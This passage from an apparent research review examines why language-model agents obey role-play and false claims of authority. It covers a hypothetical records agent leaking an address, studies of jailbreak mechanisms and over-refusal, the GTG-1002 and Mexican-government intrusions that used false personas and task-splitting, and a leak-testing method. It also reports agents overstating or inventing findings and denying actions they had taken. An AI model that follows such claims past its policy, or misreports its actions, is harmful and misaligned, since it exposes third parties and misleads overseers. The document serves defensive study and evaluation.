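The supervisor story has a user marker and reads like user text. An agent can correctly identify it as user text and still release the address. Role confusion would explain the leak only if the model internally represented the persona sentence as system text. Researchers could test this by running role probes on user messages that assign personas. For role confusion to be the explanation, the system score would have to rise on those sentences and predict which attempts end in a leak.

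One of Ye and colleagues' results makes this explanation less likely, at least for gpt-oss-20b. In that model, the system score depended mainly on position. Unmarked text at the very start of the sequence scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell with almost every later token. When they moved the model's real system text, with its correct markers, 100 tokens into the sequence, it scored about 5%. A customer's message comes after the company's instructions, so her persona sentence should score low however official it sounds. But a company rule near the end of a long system text may also barely register as system text. Ye and colleagues did not check whether other models behave this way.

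A model can resist an attack because it keeps track of where text came from, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly depend on that resemblance, which is why people who keep rewording an attack tend to succeed. If role-play is similar, an agent might refuse the well-known unrestricted personas of 2023 and still accept a less conspicuous story about a supervisor. A tester therefore can't conclude from a refusal of famous role-play prompts that the agent can tell who may authorise what.

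### How often models follow the higher-ranked instruction

A model may not follow system text over a conflicting user request, even when the request isn't disguised. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Control Illusion* with harmless conflicts, such as system text that requires at least ten sentences and a user who asks for a blog post of fewer than five. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints on matters such as language, length and capital letters. Using each constraint in turn as the higher-ranked one gave 1,200 prompts, and they wrote a longer, more realistic version of each.

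The two constraints in a pair exclude each other and a program can check both, so every answer falls into one of three groups. R1 is the share of answers that satisfy only the higher-ranked constraint, R2 the share that satisfy only the lower-ranked one, and R3 the share that satisfy neither. A further measure leaves out the answers that satisfy neither:

priority adherence ratio = R1 / (R1 + R2)

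The six models followed a single constraint 75–91% of the time when their instructions didn't conflict. When they did, the average rate of following the system's constraint (R1) ranged from 9.6% for Qwen-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 29.9% and GPT-4o at 40.8%. Stating in the system text that the model must always follow the constraint often helped, but the highest rate was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the simple prompts. The models seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama-70B did so most often, in about a fifth of its answers, and usually failed to follow the system's constraint even then.

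Role confusion may account for some of this. Ye and colleagues took 160 conflicts from the same line of work and read gpt-oss-20b's internal state before it answered. The balance between its system and user scores predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction, with an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction). Prompt length had an AUC of only 0.59.

Geng and colleagues' results show that a system marker on its own had little effect on which instruction the models followed, so a company could not rely on those models to follow an instruction merely because it was in the system text. These percentages do not estimate how often an agent would leak an address, however. Geng and colleagues tested models that are long superseded, and they deliberately left out safety rules and agents. Developers also have much more reason to train a model to protect personal data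 than to write the right number of sentences in a blog post, where a mistake harms nobody.

### Claims of rank, urgency and approval

Geng and colleagues then removed the conversation roles from the test. They put both constraints into one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. In one version, one constraint came from a chief executive and the other from an intern. Other versions set a paper in *Nature* against a personal blog, or a large majority of experts against a minority. They swapped which constraint came from the source with higher standing, so a model that ignored standing should score about 50% on the priority adherence ratio.

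| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social standing, which models learn from ordinary text, influences them more than the system and user roles that developers add later. Every model scored higher on social standing than on system markers. But a ratio below 50% means the model followed the lower-ranked constraint more often, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently followed the intern's constraint about two times in three. Job titles had a clear effect in the expected direction only on GPT-4o-mini, and hardly any on Qwen-7B. Only the expert majority influenced all three models. The comparison with system markers is also somewhat unfair,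 because the user's constraint stood beside the task in the system-marker test, which may have given it an advantage.

So a supervisor's title might sway some models and not others, and the experiment involved only formatting, which carries little risk. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the records agent. They studied *skills*, packages of written instructions, often with program code, that people install to extend what an agent can do. Many skills contain safety rules in plain English, such as asking the user before deleting anything. From 13,433 skills on a public marketplace, they selected 402 that state such rules, can change something and handle sensitive material.

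A language model wrote the requests and played the user. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a sealed test environment, and software recorded its actions as a graph of connected events. The agent violated a rule requiring confirmation if the graph contained a path from the user's request to the forbidden action with no confirmation event on it.

Li and colleagues excluded jailbreaks, imitations of system text and orders to ignore earlier instructions. But they allowed users to make claims that the agent could not check, such as that there was an emergency, that they owned the account, or that a manager had already approved the action. These claims may be true, since a real owner in a hurry might well say the same things. Li and colleagues argue that a rule is flawed from the start if enforcing it depends on the agent verifying such claims.

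An automated search of up to 50 rounds found that the agent broke at least one of a skill's own rules in 120 of the 402 skills, or 29.9%. That figure is a share of skills, not of requests, and it includes violations from every cause. Some skills asked for confirmation through a keyboard prompt that an agent cannot answer, and others relied on scripts that did not exist.

Li and colleagues report that agents accepted claims of role, urgency or approval as valid approval when a rule left a word like "confirm" undefined. It could be enough for the user to say they owned the account or to mention an earlier discussion that never took place. Rules that looked clear did not always prevent violations. In 46 of the 120 skills, another language model had rated every rule as well written. Li and colleagues give no separate rate for claims of role, urgency or approval, and they did not run matching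 requests without the claims.

When an owner skips a skill's confirmation step, or a customer says that a supervisor approved the release, the agent treats a sentence about approval as if it were the approval. The owner may be fully entitled to delete the file, so the agent breaks a rule of procedure, but the customer is not entitled to the release. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term *trust inheritance* for a related weakness, in which one part of a system accepts another part's output without an independent check. The records agent's database would likewise act on the model's conclusion that the release is approved, unless another check is built in.

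### The GTG-1002 intrusions

Claims of this kind have also worked on agents outside the laboratory. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group's operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to common hacking tools and aimed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

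Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this sort of work. It says "the key was role-play". The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Security firms do attack their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, so under that claim each request had a normal professional reason. Anthropic also mentions "established personas" without describing them. The role-play it does describe is closer to a false claim of identity and permission than to an assigned persona. The organisation under attack could have contradicted that claim.

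The operators' software also divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for a weakness or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and Anthropic says the instances had no access to the broader malicious context.

A false role gets past a refusal by adding an innocent explanation for an act that remains visible, while splitting the act into pieces removes the information that would make it suspicious. Even an agent that judged every request it saw correctly could carry out the pieces, so success through splitting alone is not evidence of semantic blindness.

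Anthropic does not report how often Claude complied with role-play alone or with task-splitting alone, so its statement that role-play was the key is a judgement rather than a measurement. Someone with the original logs could replay the tasks on a test system, both whole and split, with and without the claim to work for a security firm. If Claude refused the whole task without the claim but accepted it with the claim, the false role would be enough on its own.

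The rest of the account also calls for caution. It rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and the company has a commercial interest in how people see Claude. Its report names no victims and reproduces no prompts, so outsiders have little to check it against. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude. The 80–90% figure is Claude's share of the work and doesn't measure the quality of that work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, and the operators had to check its results.

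### The intrusion into Mexican government systems

In another case the attacker did assign Claude a persona. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found that an unknown person had written Spanish prompts telling Claude to act as an elite hacker, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026). The attacks began in December 2025, and Gambit says they yielded 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit later said the campaign targeted nine agencies and ended in mid-February 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies*.

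The extent of the theft is in dispute. Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute said they had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Anthropic did confirm that Claude was misused. A representative told reporters the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

The persona failed at first, and the attackers may have eventually succeeded by other means. According to Gambit, Claude initially warned the user about signs of malicious intent. SlashGear's *How Hackers Used A Popular AI*, which relies on reporting by VentureBeat, says the attackers also claimed to be working for a bug bounty, a reward for people who report security flaws. In this account, Claude refused until the attackers stopped pretending and gave it a plan of action. Anthropic's representative said that the hacker kept probing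 until a jailbreak succeeded, and that Claude still refused some demands after the campaign had begun.

The persona, the false purpose, the ready-made plan and persistence may all have contributed, and these reports don't show how much each did. But Claude would have had no reason to give its early warnings if it had taken the requests for ordinary work, so at that stage the persona had not hidden the harm from it.

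## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and comply?

Claude gave its warnings in the Mexican case while it was still refusing, so they don't show what happens inside a model when role-play gets it to comply. Despite the word "blindness", most of the direct evidence on what happens then favours action failure, in which the model still distinguishes the harmful request from a harmless one but doesn't act on the distinction. Nearly all of it comes from open models of modest size, because researchers need access to a model's internals to collect it.

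### What survives inside the model

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* tests this question most directly. The researchers took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public test sets, and wrote a benign counterpart for each. They gave both versions to four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, without role-play and in four role-play wrappers. The wrappers cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a security historian, or a member of a red team (people authorized to attack a system to test it). Like the supervisor story, each wrapper supplies a professional reason for the request.

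| Share of harmful requests refused | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role-play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

The role-play columns average the four wrappers. For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain prompts included a one-line system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so the wrapper was not the only change. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, and its refusals nearly disappeared too.

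A model's internal state consists of *activations*, one long list of numbers for each token at each layer. The researchers averaged the activations separately over the harmful requests and their benign counterparts, then subtracted one average from the other to get the harmful-benign contrast. Its length measures how strongly the model distinguishes the two groups, and its direction shows in what way. Because each harmful request matches its benign counterpart in topic and form, much of the difference should relate to harm.

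Let r be the contrast for plain prompts and δ the contrast for role-play prompts. The share of the plain contrast that survives is

retained contrast = (δ · r) / (r · r)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is 1 if the contrast under role-play is as strong as before and points the same way, 0.5 if it points the same way at half the length, and 0 if nothing is left along the original direction.

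The researchers computed this score on the request itself and at the start of the answer, meaning the few marker tokens that open the assistant's turn and are the last thing the model reads before it writes. They compared requests that the model refused without role-play but answered with it to requests that it refused both times. The ranges below cover the late layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 refused nothing in role-play, so it had no requests in the second group.

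| Retained contrast | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| At the request, refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.79–0.85 |
| At the start of the answer, refusal lost | 0.09–0.14 | 0.17–0.25 |
| At the start of the answer, refusal kept | 0.26–0.30 | 0.35–0.40 |

When role-play worked, the models still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones at the request itself, but little of that distinction remained where the answer began. The researchers call this *safety-relay attenuation*. They found a similar pattern with software-generated role-play prompts, so it is not limited to their own four wrappers.

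This looks like an action failure, though both measurements have other possible explanations. The wrapper keeps the harmful words of the request, so some contrast would probably remain at the request even if the model no longer treated those words as a reason to refuse. The model also reads from left to right, so its activations at the request can reflect the persona and scenario before it but not the task instructions after it. Of the two places measured, only the start of the answer can reflect the whole wrapper.

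The weak contrast at the start of the answer is also ambiguous. These models had refused the plain harmful requests and answered most of the benign ones, so the contrast between plain requests at that point probably includes preparation for a refusal. That contrast would shrink whenever a model stopped refusing, for any reason.

The wrappers may also have made the benign requests more harmful. In one test, Llama received benign requests with the red-team wrapper's scenario and task instructions. A language model judged the answers and found harmful assistance in 31.4% of them and useful help in only 14.3%. If a wrapper turns both harmful and benign requests into demands for methods of attack, a model that distinguishes them less is partly right to do so.

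### What the interventions show

The researchers tested whether the activations at the start of the answer affect refusal by editing them while the model ran. This technique, called *steering*, usually adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations. When they added the missing contrast to role-play prompts, the models refused every request at the best settings. When they removed it from plain harmful prompts, up to 96.8% of the refusals disappeared. These rates are probably too high, because the researchers used the same requests to find the contrast and to test it. But the prompts stayed the same, so the edits must have caused the change.

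The researchers then tested every combination of a wrapper's three parts: the persona, the scenario and the suffix. The suffix contains the task, the rules and the answer format. Each figure below is an average across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both test sets and all four wrappers.

| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
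| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona had very little effect on its own, but it added 14 to 31 points when combined with another part. Without the persona, the scenario and suffix together still produced harmful answers about two-thirds of the time. Much of what people call a role-play jailbreak may therefore depend more on the situation and the answer format than on the character.

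Steering also worked on requests that the researchers had not used to compute the edit. The edit reversed the average change that the scenario text made to the activations. With no persona in the prompt, harmful compliance fell by 54.5 percentage points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3. With the complete wrapper, which most resembles a real role-play attack, it fell by 68.1 points in Gemma but by only 14.1 in Llama and 10.1 in Qwen2.5, and it did not fall in Qwen3. The causal evidence for those last three models is therefore weakest in this case.

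The edits also made the models refuse more benign requests. Reversing the scenario's effect raised benign refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An agent that refuses nearly everything has a D close to zero. The edits therefore change how readily the models refuse, but they don't show that information about harm has regained its influence.

In Llama, the researchers also tried *replacement*, which means recording a component's output in one run and pasting it into another. *Attention heads* are the components that carry information from one token to another. The researchers recorded the outputs of three heads in one layer while the model processed a prompt without the scenario, then pasted them into a run with the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points on 258 requests (95% confidence interval: 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing random groups of heads had no comparable effect.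 For the suffix, the largest reduction was 33.3 points, from replacing the output of a feed-forward module, a component that processes each token separately.

Pasting the three heads' outputs in the other direction, from a run with a scenario into one without, had less effect and raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points. The heads account for some of the scenario's effect, but not all of it. Nobody knows what they respond to. The researchers suspected that the heads react to being told to act out a scenario instead of analysing it, but swapping between two wordings of the same instruction also changed the results.

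Some weaknesses affect the whole study. Nobody independently validated the benign counterparts, and no human checked a representative sample of the final labels. At least 230 of the 258 requests in the final test had already appeared in earlier analyses, so that test isn't fully independent.

### Reasoning that names the harm

Some models write out their reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. If a model identifies the harm in its trace and then helps anyway, that looks like an action failure even to someone who cannot inspect the model's activations.

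Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in *Knowing-but-Doing*. They matched each of 80 fictional characters, at four moral levels from paragons such as Superman to villains such as Voldemort, with five harmful tasks, and rewrote every task as a scene that suited the character. They ran the resulting 400 cases on eight models, four of them with visible reasoning.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the traces by answering yes or no to a list of questions. One asked whether the trace identified the request as harmful, illegal or against safety policy. Others asked whether it argued for complying in order to stay true to the character, or claimed that the harm was irrelevant because the scene was fictional. The results for villains were:

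| Model | Complied | Trace names the harm | Trace appeals to the character | Trace says it is only fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 83.8% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 54.1% | 93.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 92.9% | 17.2% | 1.0% |

Qin and colleagues do not report how often a model both named the harm and complied, but a minimum can be calculated from the table. Qwen3-32B named the harm in 66% of cases and complied in 86%, so it did both in at least 52%. The same calculation gives at least about 47% for DeepSeek and 28% for Qwen3-8B. If the labels are right, this behavior, which they call knowing-but-doing, was common in these models.

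Their headline claim, that the trace identified the harm and then justified complying in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, is harder to accept. Even if every trace that identified the harm had ended in compliance, such traces would make up at most 77% of Qwen3-32B's successful jailbreaks, and slightly less for the other two compliant models. Appeals to the character average 92% across those three models, so the headline figure probably counts all traces that justified complying, whether or not they identified the harm.

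The most common justification was staying in character. Qin and colleagues call this "moral justification", a term from psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of how people excuse their own harmful acts. Bandura used it to mean presenting harm as serving a higher purpose, whereas here it means loyalty to a persona. In at least 20% of Qwen3-8B's cases, the trace contained this justification but the model did not comply. The label may partly reflect a model thinking about its character, which good role-play requires.

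If role-play worked by making models mistake a real request for harmless fiction, that mistake should appear in the traces fairly often, but it appeared in at most 8% of cases.

Compliance also varied with the character. Qwen3-32B complied with 57.9% of the tasks without a persona. In the rewritten scenes, it complied with 16% as a paragon and 86% as a villain. The two groups of characters had different tasks, but without a persona the model complied with 60% of each set. So the model could evidently treat this kind of request as harmful while playing a hero. Playing a villain may have stopped it from recognizing the harm, but it seems more likely that the villain persona gave it a reason to comply anyway.

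Some evidence better fits a failure to recognize the harm. Between 34% and 46% of the traces from the three compliant models contained no explicit mention of it. GPT-OSS-20B's traces mentioned it most often, and that model almost always refused, as we would expect if recognition normally leads to refusal. But this is only one model, and it barely stayed in character.

### Does a trace show what drove the answer?

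A trace is more text generated by the model, so it may describe the computation that led to the answer, or it may be a plausible story with little connection to that computation. Qin and colleagues tested this by asking a judge to predict from the trace alone whether the model would comply. The judge was right 93.5% of the time.

This shows that traces contain information about the outcome, but not that the reasoning produced it. If a trace ends with a plan to give the villain's instructions, it could be used to predict the outcome perfectly even if that outcome was in effect settled before the trace began. Llama-3.1-70B, which writes no trace, also complied much more often for egoists (76.1%) than for flawed heroes (35.4%), so the effect doesn't require written reasoning.

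A better test would be to edit the trace. If deleting the sentence that mentions the harm doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't using that sentence. If adding such a sentence to a trace that lacks one produces a refusal, the omission affected the original answer.

Traces are better evidence of action failure, where the model recognises the harm and complies anyway, than of recognition failure, where it misses the harm. A trace that names the harm is fairly good evidence that the model represented it somewhere, but a model can also represent a harm without writing it down, so a trace that omits the harm is only weak evidence that the model missed it.

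### When an agent's judgement and action differ

The evidence so far concerns text answers, but *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied tool calls by Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Its scenarios, set in a simulated workspace, involved issues such as consent, identity, approval and whether a recipient may receive data, so they are close to the records agent's situation. In the main condition, the agent was able to take an action that the stated policy forbade.

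They presented each scenario in two ways. In one, the model judged a proposed action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it chose the next action from a list of tool calls. Both measurements use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs:

judgement margin = log P(ALLOW) − log P(BLOCK)

action margin = s(target) − log Σ exp s(alternative)

Here s is the average log probability per token of a complete tool call, so longer calls aren't penalised. The sum is over the permitted alternatives. The judgement is correct when the first margin is negative. A larger second margin means the model scores the forbidden call higher relative to the permitted ones.

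In 60 test scenarios, Qwen correctly judged the action as forbidden and still preferred it 16 times. Mistral did so 35 times, and Gemma did so in all 60.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the safety information had disappeared by the time the model chose an action. They trained a probe to distinguish permitted from forbidden scenarios using the model's activations while it judged them. Then they applied the probe, without further training, to activations recorded while the model chose an action, in types of scenario that were not in the probe's training data. The best AUC across many layers was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. Choosing the best layer somewhat overstates the probe's performance, but plenty of safety information was evidently still there.

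Information that a probe can read may still have no effect on what the model does. Chen and colleagues therefore found one direction in the activations that controlled the judgement and another that controlled the choice of action. Steering along the judgement direction during the judgement moved the models strongly towards BLOCK. During the choice of action, the same edit had only 1.0–3.6% of the effect of an equally large edit along the action direction.

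Chen and colleagues also put both steps into one sequence, with a written BLOCK judgement followed by the model's choice of action. Strengthening the internal judgement just before the word BLOCK had no clear effect on the later choice beyond that of a random edit. But when they put BLOCK instead of ALLOW into the prompt, all three models' preferences shifted strongly away from the forbidden call. In these models, a judgement apparently influences the action more once it is in the text than when it is only in the activations. This makes it more plausible that the content of a reasoning trace can affect an answer, though it doesn't show that the traces in *Knowing-but-Doing* did.

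This is the clearest case of action failure in agents, but it isn't semantic blindness, because the scenarios contain no role-play. An agent that prefers the forbidden call in response to a plain request resembles the invented agent that never enforces its policy. Chen and colleagues compared scores for listed tool calls instead of letting the agents act, so the counts measure preferences, not completed violations.

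Their probe results can be consistent with the weak contrast just before the answer that *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* reports. The retained-contrast score measures strength along one direction, while a probe only needs the two groups to remain separable. A signal at a tenth of its former strength may still be detectable by a probe but too weak to cause a refusal.

### The case for recognition failure

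In *Beyond Context*, Hussain, Salahuddin and Papadimitratos (2025) argue that language models cannot understand context or recognise what a user intends. Between July and September 2025, they tested ten configurations of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and two Claude models. Most of their six prompts expressed distress and asked a factual question about places where a person might come to harm. The sixth asked how a fictional character would hide a crime.

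The typical answer included sympathy, a crisis line and the requested facts. GPT-5's displayed reasoning covered sources and measurements, but not why a distressed person might want such facts. Configurations with more reasoning tended to give more precise information. Hussain and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' architecture.

If a model connects neither the distress nor the question with possible self-harm, nothing leads it to withhold the facts, and this would be a recognition failure. But two of Hussain and colleagues' own examples don't fit that explanation. In one, DeepSeek's reasoning included the possibility that the prompt signalled hidden self-harm intent, and the model gave the facts anyway. Hussain and colleagues say this supports their thesis because recognition did not lead to protective behaviour, but under the definitions used here it is an action failure. In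 the other, Claude Opus 4.1 identified the danger and withheld the details, so not all language models fail this way.

The test also has only 60 conversations, and it records behaviour but not activations. It includes no matched prompts from users who clearly meant no harm. Some of the questions could easily be innocent, such as one from a person who has lost a job and wants a quiet place with a view. A model may recognise a small risk and reasonably decide to answer. The prompts don't assign the model a persona, so they show at most that innocent context can hide a risk.

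CB-Bench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues for what they call consequence-blindness, is larger and includes the harmless cases that Hussain and colleagues lack. Each of its 600 requests consists of a background sentence, which sounds either innocent or alarming, and a question whose answer would be either harmless or dangerous. This gives four conditions:

| | Harmless outcome | Dangerous outcome |
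|---|---|---|
| **Innocent wording** | Answer | Refuse; answering counts as a jailbreak |
| **Alarming wording** | Answer; refusing counts as over-refusal | Refuse |

Wu and colleagues tested 12 open models and concentrated on the two conditions in which the wording is misleading. Jailbreak rates ranged from 17% to 84%, and over-refusal rates from 5% to 65%. Models with few errors of one kind usually made many of the other:

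| Model | Jailbreak rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.0% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 57.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8% | 46.2% |

One would expect this pattern from models that respond to wording and differ mainly in how readily they refuse. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning makes consequence-blindness worse, mainly through over-refusal. That describes the Qwen3 pair, but the two DeepSeek models refuse harmless requests less often than the ordinary models above them and answer dangerous ones far more often.

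Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the 12, recognizes harm internally, although the preceding results alone would suggest a failure to recognize it. They trained a probe only on requests where wording and outcome agreed, then tested it on requests where they conflicted. A probe that had learned to follow the wording would fail this test. The probe did badly in the early layers, identified the dangerous outcomes almost perfectly in the middle layers, and became less accurate again in the late layers.

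Qwen2.5-7B represented the consequences of a request but often failed to act on them, so "consequence-blindness" describes its behaviour better than its internal state. Consistent with this, telling the model to consider consequences cut its compliance with persuasively reworded harmful requests from 72.8% to 27.0%. Part of that drop came from general caution, since the model also answered fewer harmless requests that contained alarming words, down from 65.6% to 50.0%.

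### Which failure, in which models

The evidence favours action failure wherever researchers have looked inside a model, but it covers few models and hardly any current ones.

| Models | What researchers observed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B | In role-play, the contrast survives at the request and weakens before the answer | Action failure, with some doubt about what the contrast represents |
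| DeepSeek-v3.2, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B | In role-play, many traces name the harm before the model complies | Action failure in those cases; either failure where the trace is silent |
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Without role-play, the model judges a tool call forbidden and prefers it | Action failure, but not semantic blindness |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With misleading wording, a probe finds the dangerous outcome in the middle layers | Action failure |
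| The 12 models in the main CB-Bench comparison | Errors follow the wording | Either failure |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 | In a few chats, the model gives facts despite signs of danger | Either failure, or a defensible decision to answer |

None of these results covers the supervisor story. The role-play studies used openly harmful requests, such as help with a crime, and the role-play wrapper didn't hide the harm. A request for an address isn't alarming in itself. To recognise that it violates the policy, the agent has to consider the policy, the login record and the name on the file together, and then treat the supervisor's powers as fictional. This is harder, so recognition failure seems more likely here than in the published studies. Role confusion, in which a model mistakes the source of a text, is one possible cause.

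Researchers with access to a large current model's activations could run an experiment to separate the two failures. They could use the records agent and have the customer always ask, in the same words, for the address on one numbered file. The login record would show that the file is hers in half of the trials and somebody else's in the other half, so the wording of the request would not indicate whether the policy permits it. The researchers would test each version in three forms, with the request alone, with a captain persona added, and with the supervisor story added.

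The researchers would train a probe on the plain trials to distinguish permitted requests from violating ones, and test it on other files and wordings. They would then apply it, at the last token before the tool call, to the supervisor trials in which the agent released a stranger's address. If the probe couldn't distinguish these trials from permitted ones, and a new probe trained on supervisor trials couldn't either, that would be strong evidence of recognition failure. The new probe is needed because role-play might move the signal to a different direction without removing it. If the signal was readable at the login record and the request but not at the tool call, the model had recognised the violation but did not retain it.

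If the probe still worked, the researchers would next strengthen the signal by steering. In an action failure, this should stop the plain violations but affect the supervisor ones much less, while an edit along a direction that controls the tool call should stop both. The researchers would also need to compare these edits with random ones of the same size, and to confirm that the model still gives the customer her own address within the story. Otherwise, an edit that made the model refuse almost everything, like the one in Gemma, would look like a success.

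A company that rents a model through an interface can't do any of this, but it could pause the agent just before the tool call, copy the conversation, and ask the model in the copy whether the policy permits the release. If the model answers no there and the agent still sends the address in the original conversation, that suggests an action failure. It isn't proof, because the question may prompt a judgement the model would not have made on its own.

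## How to measure the failure in agents that act

To measure how often its agent leaks addresses in role-play, a company needs a test copy of the agent, some invented records and several hundred attempts. It doesn't need to know what happens inside the model. The tester has to decide what counts as a leak before reading the logs, because deciding afterward can produce almost any leak rate.

### The policy and the requests

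The first step is to write the policy as a rule that a program could check. For example, "Protect customers' privacy" is too vague, but it can be rewritten as "Disclose a record only if the customer number in the login record matches the owner's number on the file", which leaves almost nothing to interpret. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 rules of this kind for agents in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each rule is a short program that inspects which tool the agent calls and the values it passes. One type of rule fires when the agent leaves an approval field empty, or fills it with words that claim to skip approval.

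Gupta and colleagues also ran their rules on harmless requests, where the rules fired in 1.4–3.4% of runs, depending on the model. False alarms at that rate matter little when the measured violation rate is 40%, but they could account for all of a 3% rate.

Next, the tester builds matched requests for all four cells (plain and role-play, benign and violating). The numbered-file request from the proposed probe experiment also works for the records agent. The customer's words stay the same, and only the file's owner and the presence of the supervisor story change.

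A test with one story measures little beyond the agent's response to that story. Twenty stories by several writers would be better, and the tester should withhold some of them from the developers, who might otherwise fix the agent's responses to only those stories.

The benign cells also show whether the agent can do the job. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), Kumar, Lau and colleagues first gave each of their web-browsing agents ten harmless tasks, and they dropped one agent framework because its agents could not complete them all. If they had tested that framework only on harmful requests, its incompetence could have been mistaken for safety. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, uses benign counterparts to check whether a jailbreak makes an agent less competent. It did not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which, with a jailbreak template, scored 81.9% on the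 harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 82% on the benign ones.

### The starting state and the trials

The tester then changes only the request and keeps everything else the same, including the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, randomness setting and maximum number of steps. Before every trial, a script resets the database, the outbox and the agent's memory. Otherwise, the agent might refuse a customer only because it remembers refusing her a minute earlier.

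These settings should match the ones the company uses in deployment. Kumar and colleagues set the randomness to zero, which makes results easier to repeat. But a deployed agent usually has some randomness, and an attacker can exploit it by repeating a request.

Each request also needs repeated trials because of randomness. The tester should choose the number of trials in advance and run the four cells in mixed order, in case the provider changes something halfway through.

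### Scoring the action and the reply

The tester scores what the agent did separately from what it said. For the records agent, the tester checks what it did using the database's access log and the text that reached the customer. Giving each invented stranger a unique address helps, because a simple search can then find it in any message. An agent may also open a stranger's file without sending anything. The tester should decide beforehand whether that breaks the policy, and count it separately from a leak either way.

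An agent's reply can contradict its actions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.1 that opened a product page, typed a spam review into the form and submitted it, then said in its final message that it could not help with submitting spam. Anyone who read only that message would have recorded a refusal.

### A worked example

The last step is to report all four cells. Suppose a tester runs 200 trials in each and gets these results, which are invented:

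| Request | Carried out, of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, benign | 190 | 0.95 |
| Role-play, benign | 184 | 0.92 |
| Plain, violating | 6 | 0.03 |
| Role-play, violating | 74 | 0.37 |

D, the benign rate minus the violating rate, is 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92 for plain requests and 0.92 − 0.37 = 0.55 in role-play, a fall of 0.37. Nearly all of that fall comes from the violation rate, which rose by 0.34, while the rate of benign requests carried out fell by only 0.03. (The fall in D equals the role-play violation rate by coincidence.) In role-play, this agent still distinguishes the two kinds of request, but much less well, and it leaks more than a third of the time.

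For a rate p from n independent trials, an approximate 95% interval is

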